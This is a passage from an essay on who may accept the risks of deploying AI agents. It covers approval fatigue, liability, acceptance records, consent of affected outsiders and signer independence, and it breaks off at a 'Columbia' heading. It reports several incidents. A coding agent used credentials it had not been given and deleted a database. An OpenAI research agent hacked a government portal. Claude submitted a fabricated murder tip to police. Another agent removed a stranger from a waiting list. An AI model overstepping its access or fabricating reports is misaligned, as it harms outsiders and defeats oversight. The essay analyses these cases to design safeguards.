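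The idea applies to a programmer whose manager tells her to use a coding agent. She formally controls the agent because it waits for her answer. But if she resembles Anthropic's testers, by her fifty-first prompt she will stop only about 1 in 20 dangerous commands. The log will record her approval, but not that almost anyone in her position would have done the same.

Elish's idea fits PocketOS only in part. Crane reports that there was no prompt before the deletion, which took nine seconds and gave him no chance to intervene, so blaming him for the command itself would be a clear case of what Elish describes. But he did control the backups and where his company kept its tokens. He also published a long complaint against both vendors instead of quietly taking the blame, and Tom's Hardware read Railway's reply as admitting some culpability. Elish's idea explains who gets blamed for a failure,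 but not who bears the loss. The car rental businesses suffered heavily, though nobody blamed them.

In *Moffatt*, the tribunal refused to let the airline shift responsibility to its chatbot or to a customer who had not checked the chatbot's answer. California's AB 316 now bars vendors from blaming the machine, but they can still blame the user by arguing that the user approved the command. The law may make that argument more attractive, because the user is one of the few parties left to blame.

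### What liability does to vendors

When users bear the losses, a vendor has less reason to prevent them. Suppose a hosting company has 100,000 customers, and each year 20 of them lose a database to accidental deletion, which costs each of them $50,000. A delay that lets customers undo deletions would cost the company $200,000 a year and prevent 18 of the 20 losses.

18 × $50,000 = $900,000

The delay is well worth adding. But if the contract caps the company's liability at $1,000 per customer, the delay saves the company at most $18,000 in compensation. The company would lose money by adding it unless customers noticed and cared.

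Customers do sometimes notice, so reputation is a real incentive. Railway changed its API within days of Crane's post, without waiting for a court. It already knew how to build the delay, because its dashboard had one. But the incentive worked here only after the damage was done, and because the complaint attracted so much attention.

Making the hosting company pay for all the losses would raise prices very little in this example, although the standard objection to liability is that it raises prices and slows useful products. The company would add the delay for $2 per customer and pay $100,000 for the two remaining losses, which is another $1 per customer. Customers would pay $3 more a year and no longer bear an average loss of $10.

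The reply is much stronger when the vendor cannot cheaply prevent the harm, as with subscribers who connect an agent to their bank accounts. Withholding a useful feature can also hurt users. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its team and enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The more productive teams may have been the first to adopt it, but if even part of the difference comes from auto mode, a vendor that held it back for fear of lawsuits would make those users less productive. That fear would be strongest at small firms, since a single large claim could ruin them.

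Full compensation would also give users less reason to take precautions, such as keeping a copy of a database elsewhere. The Product Liability Directive deals with this by letting courts reduce an award if the injured person was partly at fault, as do many other laws. This seems better than making either side bear the whole loss. Each party would then be responsible for the precautions it could have taken: delaying deletions for Railway, keeping separate backups for PocketOS, and stopping its agent from using credentials it had not been given for Cursor.

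Reducing users' damages when they are at fault gives vendors a reason to collect evidence of that fault, and permission prompts are an easy way to do it. A vendor that fears liability could ask for approval more often, knowing that people will agree and that the log will record it. A court that treats every approval as careless would encourage this. It would do better to consider how many prompts the user had already answered that day, whether this one made the danger clear, and what proportion of people in the vendor's own tests had stopped the command.

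## Whether anyone can accept a risk that has not been characterised

Nobody had accepted the risk that an agent would erase PocketOS's database, although a careful engineer could have described that risk beforehand. Other agents have such broad tasks and access that nobody can say in advance how they might go wrong, and people disagree about whether an organisation can accept the risk of running one. Some argue that a person can only sign for a risk that has been described, so nobody can validly sign for an open-ended agent. Others argue that organisations have always run systems they only partly understood, and can do so responsibly if they limit the damage those systems can do and keep checking them.

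The argument against signing has three premises:

1. To accept a risk, a person needs a description of it.
2. To describe a system's risk, an assessor needs a list of what the system may do.
3. Nobody can write that list for an open-ended agent.

If all three are true, no executive can accept such an agent's risk, however senior she is.

### Whether the assessor needs a list

The demand for a list comes from conventional risk assessment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, says this demand explains why companies so often leave general-purpose agents in the experimental stage or narrow their scope. The institute's consultations with companies suggest that narrowing is common. Customer-service agents, for example, typically follow a handbook and refuse to answer when they find no relevant source.

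This shows what assessors are willing to sign, but not that they need a list. US bank regulators did not ask for one in their 2011 guidance on financial models. According to *From Model Risk to Agent Risk*, they asked whether a model was conceptually sound, whether it kept performing as intended, and whether actual outcomes supported its continued use.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual actions. A bank can let a manager lend up to a certain amount without listing every loan she might make. The paper applies the same idea to agents through a "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without asking:

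D = {a : σ(a) and ε(a) and π(a) and ι(a)}

An action falls inside the envelope only if it meets four conditions, which the paper calls semantic (σ), evidentiary (ε), procedural (π) and institutional (ι). For a refund, these might mean that the customer asked for one, the warehouse has scanned the parcel, the identity check is complete and the amount is below €1,500. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or do nothing outside it. The more severe an action's consequences, the more confidence the paper requires that all four conditions hold.

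A short rule can cover millions of refunds that nobody has listed, but it is only as reliable as whatever checks it. A payment system can check the amount of a refund, but checking whether the customer really asked for one may depend on a model's reading of the conversation, which is one of the things in doubt. Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated. Cuneo and colleagues would therefore have the signer consider sequences, simultaneous actions and total exposure as well as each kind of action.

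### Describing the harm instead of the behaviour

The need to describe a risk before accepting it is harder to dispute, because an informed decision has to be about something. But the description can be of the possible harm rather than its causes. A shopkeeper who accepts the risk of fire cannot list every way one might start, but she knows what the building and stock are worth.

van Lier and colleagues make a similar point about animals, which behave unpredictably but within limits set by their bodies, their past and their surroundings. A farmer does not know what a horse will do next, but he knows which fences it cannot jump. They consider a residual risk limited only if there are credible limits on the harm. Those limits depend on how many people the system could hurt and how vulnerable they are, whether the effects are reversible, what resources the system has, and whether small harms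 could add up. If nobody can establish such limits, they recommend narrower use, stronger safeguards or no deployment. Their paper is conceptual and concerns robots that keep learning, but the reasoning applies equally well to software with a refund tool.

*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent the company built to help its staff respond to security incidents. The agent could read production logs, post Slack messages and draft documents. The worst outcome the security team could come up with was that some mildly sensitive log lines would appear in a restricted channel.

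In November 2025 the team gave the agent a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any human arrived. It then asked a coding agent over Slack to prepare a fix. A person reviewed the change before it went into production.

Clinton concludes that controls can work even when behaviour is new, since the repair still needed human review. The case also gives the sceptics some support. The security team had listed the agent's tools correctly, but one tool led to a second agent with abilities the first lacked. The worst outcome became a code change containing a log line, which was still minor, but the team had not foreseen it. Anthropic sells agents and chose which case to report.

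The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported a less fortunate case in August, in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. A rule in the booking system that let the agent change only its own user's entry would have prevented the removal, even if nobody could have predicted that the agent would take this shortcut.

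So the argument against signing succeeds if nobody can credibly limit the greatest harm an agent could do, but surprising behaviour alone is not enough.

### Apprentices and plans

Companies hire managers without first listing everything they might do, which seems to support accepting an agent's risks before they have been characterised. In *Accountable partial understanding*, security researcher Josiah Dykstra gives four reasons to be cautious about comparing agents with employees. Employers can question and punish an employee. She works at a pace reviewers can follow and is harder for outsiders to manipulate. She also often says when she is unsure, while an agent's fluent answers reveal much less about how reliable they are. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that an employee may hold back from something she is permitted to do because it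 would be inappropriate in the circumstances.

The Gradient Institute nevertheless suggests that companies might judge an agent as they would an apprentice, by collecting evidence of its work over time. But it adds that the accountability would not be equivalent, because nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable.

The objection is right but has limited force. An apprentice's record helps to predict her future work, and an agent can build up a record too, although a change of model may make that record irrelevant. The agent lacks the fear of dismissal that gives the apprentice a reason to be careful, so the retailer has to make up for that with limits and monitoring. The executive who accepts the risk is still answerable for it.

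The institute also suggests approving the agent's plans instead of the agent itself. Suppose a storm delays 400 parcels, and the agent proposes to email the customers and give each a €10 voucher. A manager can see that the vouchers will cost €4,000 and refuse. For this one task, the assessor has a complete list of actions. People also seem to judge plans more critically than single actions, as the rejection rates in Claude Code suggest.

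Approving plans would suit large, unusual tasks but not three million conversations a year. Agents also revise their plans as they work, so conditions that suited a task at the start may not suit it later. An approval should therefore cover only the listed steps, and software should block any others until the manager approves a new plan. Somebody must still accept the risk that a sensible-looking plan is wrong. The institute presents plan approval as a possibility and reports no trial of it.

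### Accountable partial understanding

Dykstra's paper sets six conditions under which an organisation might responsibly run a system it only partly understands. He discusses an AI-assisted update that closes a security hole in a device that delivers insulin automatically. Tests may show that attackers can no longer use the hole, but the update might also affect how the device behaves when its sensor gives noisy readings or the patient's glucose is low. The table applies his conditions to this example.

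| Condition | For the insulin update |
|---|---|
| Bounded scope and explicit assumptions | The claim covers one security flaw and assumes the sensor behaves as it did in the tests |
| Inspectable evidence | Reviewers can examine the code and test results without relying on the AI's summary |
| Assigned responsibility | A named person or role approves the release and accepts the remaining uncertainty |
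| Visible residual unknowns | A register shows that clinical validation is incomplete |
| Actionability | Clinicians and patients know what changed and what they can do about it |
| Temporal maintenance | A new sensor or software version reopens the assessment |

Dykstra's six conditions concern what the person deciding knows about the uncertainty, who is responsible for it and what would change the assessment. He warns that without them, risk acceptance can become a ritual. Accepting the risk is a separate decision about whether to go ahead, and a manufacturer could meet all six conditions and still rightly refuse to release the update. The conditions do not determine how much uncertainty is too much, and Dykstra leaves open which unknowns an operator may accept and which an executive, a regulator or the people affected must accept.

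He also proposes a measure called invalidation latency, the time an organisation takes to recognise that its earlier understanding no longer applies. An auditor could test it by changing a tool's permissions or cutting off some monitoring data, and timing how long the system takes to identify the affected claims and, if necessary, reduce the agent's authority.

The measure matters because delay causes harm. If a new model raises the retailer's successful manipulations from 30 a year to 60, the extra incidents before anyone notices are

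(60 − 30) × delay in years

A six-month delay allows 15 of them, compared with about 0.1 for a one-day delay. Clinton likewise warns that a risk register reviewed quarterly cannot keep up with systems that change more often.

Dykstra's paper is conceptual. He calls his proposal "a framework, not a completed method" and reports no test of the conditions or of invalidation latency in a working organisation. The case for responsible acceptance therefore rests mostly on argument and a few examples such as Anthropic's.

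### An acceptance record for the retailer

The retailer could put these ideas into a one-page record. The figures are invented, like those for the agent. A full record would also need an estimate of the agent's ordinary mistakes.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | The customer-service agent, with a named model version; it reads orders and customer records and pays refunds |
| Limits | €1,500 per refund and €40,000 a day without an employee's approval; one customer record per conversation |
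| Estimate | 30 successful manipulations a year, with a range of 20 to 43 from testing error alone |
| Assumptions | 1 in 1,000 conversations contains an attempt; real attempts resemble the tested ones |
| Unknown | Success of untested attacks; share of incidents that staff miss; behaviour towards customers' own AI agents |
| Signer | The chief operating officer, who can refuse |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027 |
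| Cancelled by | A new model version, a new tool, or a fourth incident in any month |

The range assumes that the retailer ran 3,000 simulated attacks and 30 succeeded. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could then produce about 20 to 43 incidents a year. The number of real attacks is also uncertain. If 1 conversation in 500 contains an attempt, the estimate doubles to 60 incidents. The range also does not account for the possibility, raised by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, that an agent behaves differently when someone is evaluating it.

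The limits matter most if the estimate is badly wrong. An attack that worked every time could take at most €40,000 a day, provided the payment system enforces the cap. The limit of one record per conversation protects addresses much less, because the agent handles about 8,200 conversations a day and thousands of addresses could still leak. Before signing, the chief operating officer should insist on the safer design, in which the agent never displays an address.

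Each unknown also needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. The Gradient Institute reports that consumers' own agents are starting to use customer-facing services, many of which companies may have tested only with humans. The head of security might have until the end of February to test the retailer's agent with consumers' agents. If she misses that date, the limit on refunds the retailer's agent can issue without review could fall to €50. Dykstra also suggests that acceptance of an unknown may expire, since a gap that is tolerable in an emergency may not be acceptable for long.

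A new model cancels the acceptance even if nothing else changes, for the reason Anthropic's incident agent illustrates. The retailer could soften this rule with something like FDA's change control plans, or keep the whole record under review as in NIST's ongoing authorization. Cuneo and colleagues would let staff narrow or suspend an agent's activity as a protective response, but require a new decision to expand it. A night-shift employee could then lower the refund limit, but only the chief operating officer could raise it.

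### How often the fourth incident would come by chance

The last trigger looks strict and sensible, since 30 incidents a year is only 2.5 a month. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of such events. The chance of four or more is

P(N ≥ 4) = 1 − e^(−2.5) × (1 + 2.5 + 2.5²/2 + 2.5³/6) ≈ 0.24

The trigger would therefore fire in about one month in four even if nothing had changed. Over the six months of the acceptance, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%. If "any month" means any 30 consecutive days, the chance is higher. The record would usually lapse well before its expiry date because of ordinary variation that the chief operating officer had already accepted.

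A higher threshold reduces false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change:

| Trigger | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in six months | Average wait if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth incident | 24% | 81% | 1.4 months |
| Sixth incident | 4% | 23% | 2.6 months |
| Seventh incident | 1.4% | 8% | 4.2 months |

The choice of threshold therefore affects invalidation latency. After a doubling, the trigger at four incidents allows 3 or 4 extra manipulations on average, and the one at seven allows 10 or 11. False alarms are also a problem, because a signer who has renewed the same acceptance three times for no reason may stop reading it, as programmers stop reading permission prompts. The retailer could use both thresholds. After a fourth incident, the head of security would have to investigate within a week while the agent keeps running, and a seventh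 would cancel the acceptance.

The calculation assumes that incidents are independent, which may be wrong. The Gradient Institute notes that copies of an agent share the same flaws, so a trick that works on one can work on all of them. If somebody posts such a trick online, the retailer might see ten incidents in an afternoon after a quiet month. The trigger at seven would then fire more often than the table suggests, usually for a good reason.

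Missed incidents cause the opposite problem. If staff find only half of them, a rise to 60 a year looks like the accepted 30. Cuneo and colleagues note more generally that an absence of incidents is informative only if the organisation would have detected them. Before setting any threshold, the retailer should therefore estimate how many incidents it misses, for example by auditing a random sample of refunds.

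Counting also works poorly for failures nobody foresaw, which are the ones at issue in this dispute. The retailer needs triggers for these, based on events that should never happen if the record is correct. One refund of €2,000 without an employee's approval would show that the payment limit had failed. One change to the account of a customer who was not part of the conversation would show that the agent could do something the scope left out. Either event should cancel the acceptance at once, and random variation in the number of ordinary frauds would never set off these triggers.

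### An agent too broad for the record

Suppose the head of customer service now wants the agent to resolve any complaint, and asks for a web browser, an email account and permission to add tools as needed. The chief operating officer could not complete the entry for scope, and no cap on refunds would limit what the agent might promise by email or buy online. She should refuse to sign, because even if she honestly wrote "unknown" in every row, she would not be accepting any particular risk.

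Clinton warns that employees who are refused an agent may connect one on their own, where nobody monitors it or can switch it off. This is a good reason to offer a narrower version quickly. Anthropic usually enables an agent for a small group, watches what it does and then expands access. The retailer could start by letting the agent open the tracking pages of its three delivery companies and draft emails for an employee to send. The agent could send a manager a separate plan for each complaint that needed more.

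## Whether one party may accept a risk that others bear

Even if the retailer's chief operating officer describes a risk accurately, limits it and sets an expiry date, he or she may still be accepting harm that falls mainly on other people. Suppose each of the 24 wrongful refunds a year costs the retailer €250, and each of the 6 customers whose addresses leak suffers harm worth €7,500. Averaged over the 30 successful manipulations a year, that is €200 for the retailer and €1,500 for its customers. A second identity check would cost €15,000 a year and halve both kinds of incident.

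Saving to the retailer: 15 × €200 = €3,000

Saving to customers: 15 × €1,500 = €22,500

A retailer that counts only its own losses declines the check, because it would pay €15,000 to save €3,000. If it also counts its customers' losses, the check prevents €25,500 of harm and is worth buying. The retailer can make the wrong choice even if its estimate is accurate and the right executive signed off.

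The board gives her the authority to sign and can give her power over the retailer's money, staff and systems, but it cannot give her a right to endanger customers unless the retailer has that right. Her signature therefore shows who accepted the risk for the retailer, but not whether the retailer was entitled to accept it for anyone else.

Whether the retailer may decline the check depends on what it owes the customers who would be harmed, and adding up everyone's losses doesn't settle that either. If the check cost €30,000, more than the harm it prevented, declining it would reduce total losses. The retailer would be €27,000 better off, but three more customers a year would each suffer €7,500 of harm.

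### Compensation, public limits and consent

One view is that an organisation may take any lawful risk as long as it pays for the harm. Full compensation would make the customers' losses the retailer's own, so the €15,000 check would save it €25,500 and it would buy the check without being told to. The company that knows the agent best would decide, without having to wait for permission.

Compensation doesn't have to be complete to have this effect. If customers recover a share *r* of their losses, the retailer has a reason to buy the check when

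15 × (€200 + r × €1,500) > €15,000

which requires *r* to be more than about 53%. Customers may well recover less. A woman who never learns how a stranger found her address cannot claim, and contracts and the gaps in liability law leave many other losses where they fall. Nor would €7,500 settle the matter if a violent former husband found her.

On a second view, an organisation may expose outsiders to risk only within limits set by a public authority. In guidance from 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive put the limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. The EU AI Act's duty to suspend a high-risk system and the duty under Article 36 of the GDPR to consult a data protection authority are also public limits. Such limits protect people who will never know they were in danger, and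 voters can remove a government that sets them badly.

But public limits often come after the technology, and they leave companies a lot of discretion. The retailer's agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, and no rule specifically requires the second identity check. The retailer could still legally decline the check to save €12,000 a year.

The most demanding view is that the people exposed to a risk, or someone who speaks for them, must agree to it. Those people know things about their own lives that the retailer doesn't, such as who must not find out where they live. They also have no reason to value the retailer's €12,000 above their own safety. Engineers who build weapons and spacecraft have worked under a version of this rule for years.

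### Concurrence in system safety

*MIL-STD-882E* (2012) is the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, the branch of engineering concerned with preventing accidents. It classifies each risk as high, serious, medium or low by how severe an accident would be and how probable it is. An accident that could kill someone is a high risk if it is likely to happen at some point in the system's life, and a serious one if it is unlikely but possible. The standard's current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), defers to the department's acquisition instructions on who may accept each class of risk. Those instructions have long required a more senior official to accept a greater risk.

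| Class of risk | Who accepts it | Must the user representative concur? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The military service's top acquisition official | Yes |
| Serious | A programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes | Yes |
| Medium or low | The programme manager | No |

The user representative speaks for the people who will operate and maintain the equipment. AcqNotes' *element 7 accept risk and document* reproduces a passage under which the representative takes part throughout the system's life and "shall provide formal concurrence before all Serious and High risk acceptance decisions". The acquisition official cannot accept these risks alone because soldiers, rather than acquisition staff, will be inside the vehicle if it rolls over.

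The standard also requires the representative to be at a level equivalent to the official who accepts the risk, so that a junior officer does not have to refuse a senior one. The official must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. If accident reports later show that the risk is higher than people thought, someone must accept the revised risk.

This still falls short of consent by those in danger. The representative is a command or an agency, which may want the vehicle quickly, and the driver has no say. Civilians who share the road with the vehicle have no separate say under the rule either. The rule also covers only risks from the equipment itself. A commander in the field can accept the risks of an operation without asking the acquisition officials.

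NASA's risk management rules, NPR 8000.4, come closer to requiring individual consent. When a decision involves a risk to human safety, the people who will take the risk, or their official spokesperson and chain of supervisors, must formally consent to it. The responsible manager must separately accept the risk, and technical authorities outside the project must concur. An astronaut is nearly ideal for giving this consent because she volunteered, has years of training and can question the engineers. She can also refuse a flight, though she may fear losing the next one if she does.

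People under the flight path are much harder to ask. NASA's project management rules have made the agency's Administrator the official spokesperson who consents to exceptional risks for the public. The Administrator answers to the president, who answers to voters, so the arrangement is somewhat democratic, but the Administrator also runs the agency that wants to launch. If the retailer copied this rule, its chief executive would consent on behalf of its customers, and they would gain almost nothing.

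The retailer would do better to copy the division of risks into classes. A wrongful refund of €250 costs only the retailer, so no outsider needs to agree to it. A customer's leaked address could lead to an assault, and although that is unlikely, the risk would count as serious. The chief operating officer would then need the concurrence of someone who represented the customers and whom she could not overrule.

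### Who bears the risk, who accepts it and who gets redress

In an October 2026 paper, van Lier and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds for looking beyond the size of a risk. They compare an autonomous system to a playground where most falls do little harm. To judge whether the playground is safe, one would also want to know how often children fall, which children are most exposed to serious injury, and whether the builder could reasonably have done more. They ask that a residual risk be limited, justified and open to revision. A frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair, but an irreversible catastrophe is not acceptable just because it is unlikely.

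The retailer's decision fails the condition of justification. Van Lier and colleagues want an organisation to be able to justify in public its decision to tolerate residual risk. They point out that even a small risk may be unfair if the whole burden falls on workers or vulnerable users. To defend its choice honestly, the retailer would have to tell its customers that it declined a €15,000 check because most of the €25,500 in harm would be theirs, and it is hard to imagine a company publishing that.

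They would also consider who can obtain protection or redress. The retailer's customers bear most of a risk that an executive accepts, and they can get redress only if they discover what happened and can prove it. Either a say beforehand or quick, generous redress would make the lack of the other matter less, but the customers have neither.

The paper proposes that a group of practitioners, regulators, social scientists, ethicists and others with a stake in the outcome should decide whether a robot is suitable for a particular setting. The group could find the remaining risk acceptable, reject the deployment or ask for further reductions. It would bring in knowledge that the developer lacks, but its approval wouldn't amount to consent from the people exposed to the risk, because the paper doesn't give them a veto. For example, a nurse in the group could oppose a hospital robot and still have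 to work beside it.

The paper leaves open who would oversee the process and what would change for systems based on language models. Its procedure, in which a robot learns in a museum or hospital before anyone takes it home, would need adapting for an agent that handles refunds.

### The Medicare portal

Two incidents in 2026 affected people who had no contract with the company running the agent and received no service from it. In both, the company was testing or using its own model internally, so it could not argue that the people affected had chosen the product.

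On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, the agent hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file on the server, but the company found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

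OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It notified Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, so the government caused part of the delay. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* that officials were furious that OpenAI had taken so many months.

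If OpenAI only had to pay for the harm, it might owe Services Australia the cost of the investigation and repairs, which kept analysts working overnight. That is probably a small sum for OpenAI, and a company can easily decide that an experiment is worth it. Services Australia also could not have claimed anything in June, July or August, because it didn't know about the breach. Compensation works badly when the victim has to learn of the injury from the party that would pay for it.

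Australia's laws against unauthorised access to computers did set public limits. But such laws generally depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are awkward to apply to a company whose agent did something the company had not foreseen. They also don't specify what safeguards a company needs before it connects an experimental agent to the internet. The government has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

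OpenAI could have made consent practical by limiting which sites its agent could reach, even though it could not have known in June that the agent would end up at this particular portal. A list limited to public data sources that permit automated access would have kept the agent away from everyone else's servers. The company would have lost some realism and perhaps some useful findings, but it would have needed the agreement of only a few site owners instead of imposing a risk on every owner of a badly secured website.

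### The Philadelphia tip

On the night of 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms altogether.

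Anthropic found the tip on 28 September. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October, and they then confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". The police called the delay "unacceptable" and reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

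Both descriptions can be right, because one is about the actual harm and the other is about the possible harm. The tip did little harm because it ended up among the spam. That safeguard belonged to the police, and Anthropic had no way of knowing how well it worked. A false tip that got through could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent man who lived on that street. So the impact is weak evidence about whether Anthropic was entitled to take the risk.

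An obligation to pay would have achieved even less here than in Australia, because the financial loss was close to zero and people don't normally bill for being lied to. The police objected to an AI system "presenting fabricated information" as though it came from a witness. Anthropic may sincerely have considered the matter minor, but a company that imposes a risk is badly placed to decide how much it should matter to the people who bear it.

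In this case, consent would have been fairly easy to get. The test needed ordinary web pages, so Anthropic could have used copies, or live sites whose owners had agreed to take part. It has since moved some public evaluations offline and turned off live internet access for all its internal ones until it is confident in its monitoring. For this type of test, at least, selecting random sites from the live web was convenient but unnecessary, so the difficulty of asking every website owner in the world is a poor excuse for not getting consent.

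### If everyone had a veto

The obvious objection to requiring consent is that it would stop nearly every technology. Cars endanger pedestrians and power stations pollute the air, and nobody has asked each person affected. Suppose the retailer holds records on 5,000,000 customers, and each of them independently has only a one-in-a-million chance of objecting to the agent. The probability that all of them agree is

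(1 − 1/1,000,000)^5,000,000 ≈ e^(−5) ≈ 0.7%

Requiring everyone's agreement would therefore almost certainly forbid an agent that nearly everyone was happy with. It would also encourage some customers to withhold their agreement until they were paid.

A veto can also harm people. If fraudsters used to fool the retailer's human staff 80 times a year, with the same mix of consequences, they obtained 16 addresses a year, compared with 6 from the agent. A customer who blocked the agent would expose other customers to that larger risk without their consent. Leaving things as they are is therefore not automatically exempt from needing permission.

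These arguments defeat a requirement of unanimous consent, but the Defense Department and NASA require only the agreement of a representative, or of the particular people who will take the risk. Both organisations still build aircraft and launch rockets under these rules. US medical research rules similarly allow doctors to test an emergency treatment on unconscious patients without their consent, but only if the researchers first consult representatives of the community the patients will come from and publicly disclose the study's risks, and an ethics board approves the study.

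The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues instead that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian accepts some danger from other people's cars and benefits from the ambulances and deliveries that use the same roads. This explains why most everyday risks need no individual consent, and it identifies the ones that need further justification. Most of the retailer's customers gain a little from faster service and face a tiny risk, but a customer who is hiding from a violent man faces a much larger risk for the same benefit, so the exchange may not work to her advantage.

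Protecting a customer doesn't require 5,000,000 signatures if customers can keep their own records out of the agent's reach. Each can then refuse her own exposure without deciding for anyone else. Some risks don't allow this, such as polluted air, which nobody can opt out of, but an agent's access to records is easy to restrict for each customer separately.

### A spokesperson for the retailer's customers

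An opt-out helps only customers who know they need it, so someone still has to speak for the others. Van Lier and colleagues describe a similar problem, which is deciding who may legitimately choose an AI system's values when it is impractical for everyone to take part. The retailer should not appoint one of its own managers to do this. Even the head of customer service, who hears the most complaints in the company, wants the launch.

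A consumer association could nominate the spokesperson, or customers could elect a small panel. Whoever is chosen should see all the test results, including the unfavourable ones, and should not depend on the retailer's goodwill to keep the position. The retailer should need the spokesperson's agreement to accept the risk of leaked addresses, but not to accept losses from fraud, which the retailer itself bears. A representative who could veto everything would soon either obstruct the retailer or approve whatever it proposed.

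Such a person could be wrong. She might block a useful agent after reading one alarming news story, or come to share the managers' outlook after a year of friendly meetings. The retailer could require written reasons for a refusal and limit her term. If she refused because of the addresses, the retailer could buy the second identity check or redesign the agent so that it never displayed addresses, and then ask her again.

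The retailer could also give itself a stronger reason to be careful by promising to inform every customer whose address it finds the agent has leaked and to pay her €7,500 without requiring a claim. If it discovered every leak, the second identity check would save it €25,500 a year, and the chief operating officer would want the check without a spokesperson having to ask for it. If staff discovered only half of the leaks, the check would save €14,250, which is less than the €15,000 it costs, so the retailer would still decline it on purely financial grounds.

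## Whether the person who signs should be independent of the launch

The retailer's chief operating officer is well placed to sign because she answers for both the agent's savings and its failures. But she also wants the savings, and if she has promised the board lower costs by spring, she will read a test report hoping it lets her go ahead. A signer with no stake in the launch would read it more impartially, but might see only the dangers.

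### What a stake does to judgement

People with a stake in an outcome can misjudge evidence without being dishonest. In an experiment published in 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of students negotiate over a real lawsuit and guess what the judge had awarded. Both sides read the same documents and earned a bonus for an accurate guess. Students playing the plaintiff still guessed about $19,000 more than those playing the defendant. When students learned their roles only after reading the documents, the gap fell to about $7,000. An executive who promises savings from an agent before reading its test results is in a similar position to the students who knew their roles from the start.

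An independent signer can lean the other way, towards refusing, if the retailer blames her for failures but never for delays. Suppose the retailer considers ten agents a year. Eight would each bring a net benefit of €100,000 to the retailer and its customers, and two would each do €300,000 of net harm. An enthusiastic signer who approves all ten produces

8 × €100,000 − 2 × €300,000 = €200,000

A cautious signer who blocks both harmful agents and four of the good ones produces €400,000. If she blocked seven good ones, she would produce only €100,000, less than the enthusiast. But if each harmful agent did €1,000,000 of harm, even a signer who refused everything would do better than one who approved everything. The case for independence is therefore strongest where the worst outcome is very bad, and fairly weak where an agent's mistakes are small and easy to undo.

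### Advice, vetoes, second signatures and audits

A company can keep an accountable signer and still involve someone independent. The mildest way is to add a separate adviser. The retailer's head of security, for example, could write a recommendation that the chief operating officer may reject if she gives her reasons in writing. This leaves the decision with someone who can see the benefits, but the advice is worth little if the adviser depends on her for promotion.

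A veto lets the head of security stop the launch but not approve it alone. She does not have to consider the benefits, so the retailer might send any veto to the board, which could uphold or lift it within a week.

If a launch requires a second signature, the agent stays off until another person agrees. Under a veto, the launch would go ahead if that person was busy or on holiday and didn't respond. A second signature adds most when the signers have separate sources of information. If each would independently spot 60% of bad launches, together they would miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), whereas they could miss as many as 40% if both read the same summary.

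An outside auditor checks the evidence or the procedure and reports on it, usually without any power over the launch.

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. A presidential commission led by William Rogers investigated how NASA had decided to launch.

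The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's booster managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged this advice on a conference call. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer, and a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a vice president in Utah signed it instead. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer".

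Jesse Moore, the NASA official with final authority over the launch, and the others who made the decision did not know about Thiokol's original advice, the engineers' continuing opposition or the recent history of O-ring trouble, according to the commission. They also did not know that Marshall's booster manager had placed a formal constraint on launches after earlier damage to the seals and then waived it for six flights in a row. Moore approved the launch without being told about the O-ring risk, so in practice the managers responsible for keeping the boosters on schedule had accepted it for him.

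The commission recommended a safety office independent of NASA's programmes, headed by an official who reported directly to the agency's Administrator. NASA created one that year.

### Columbia

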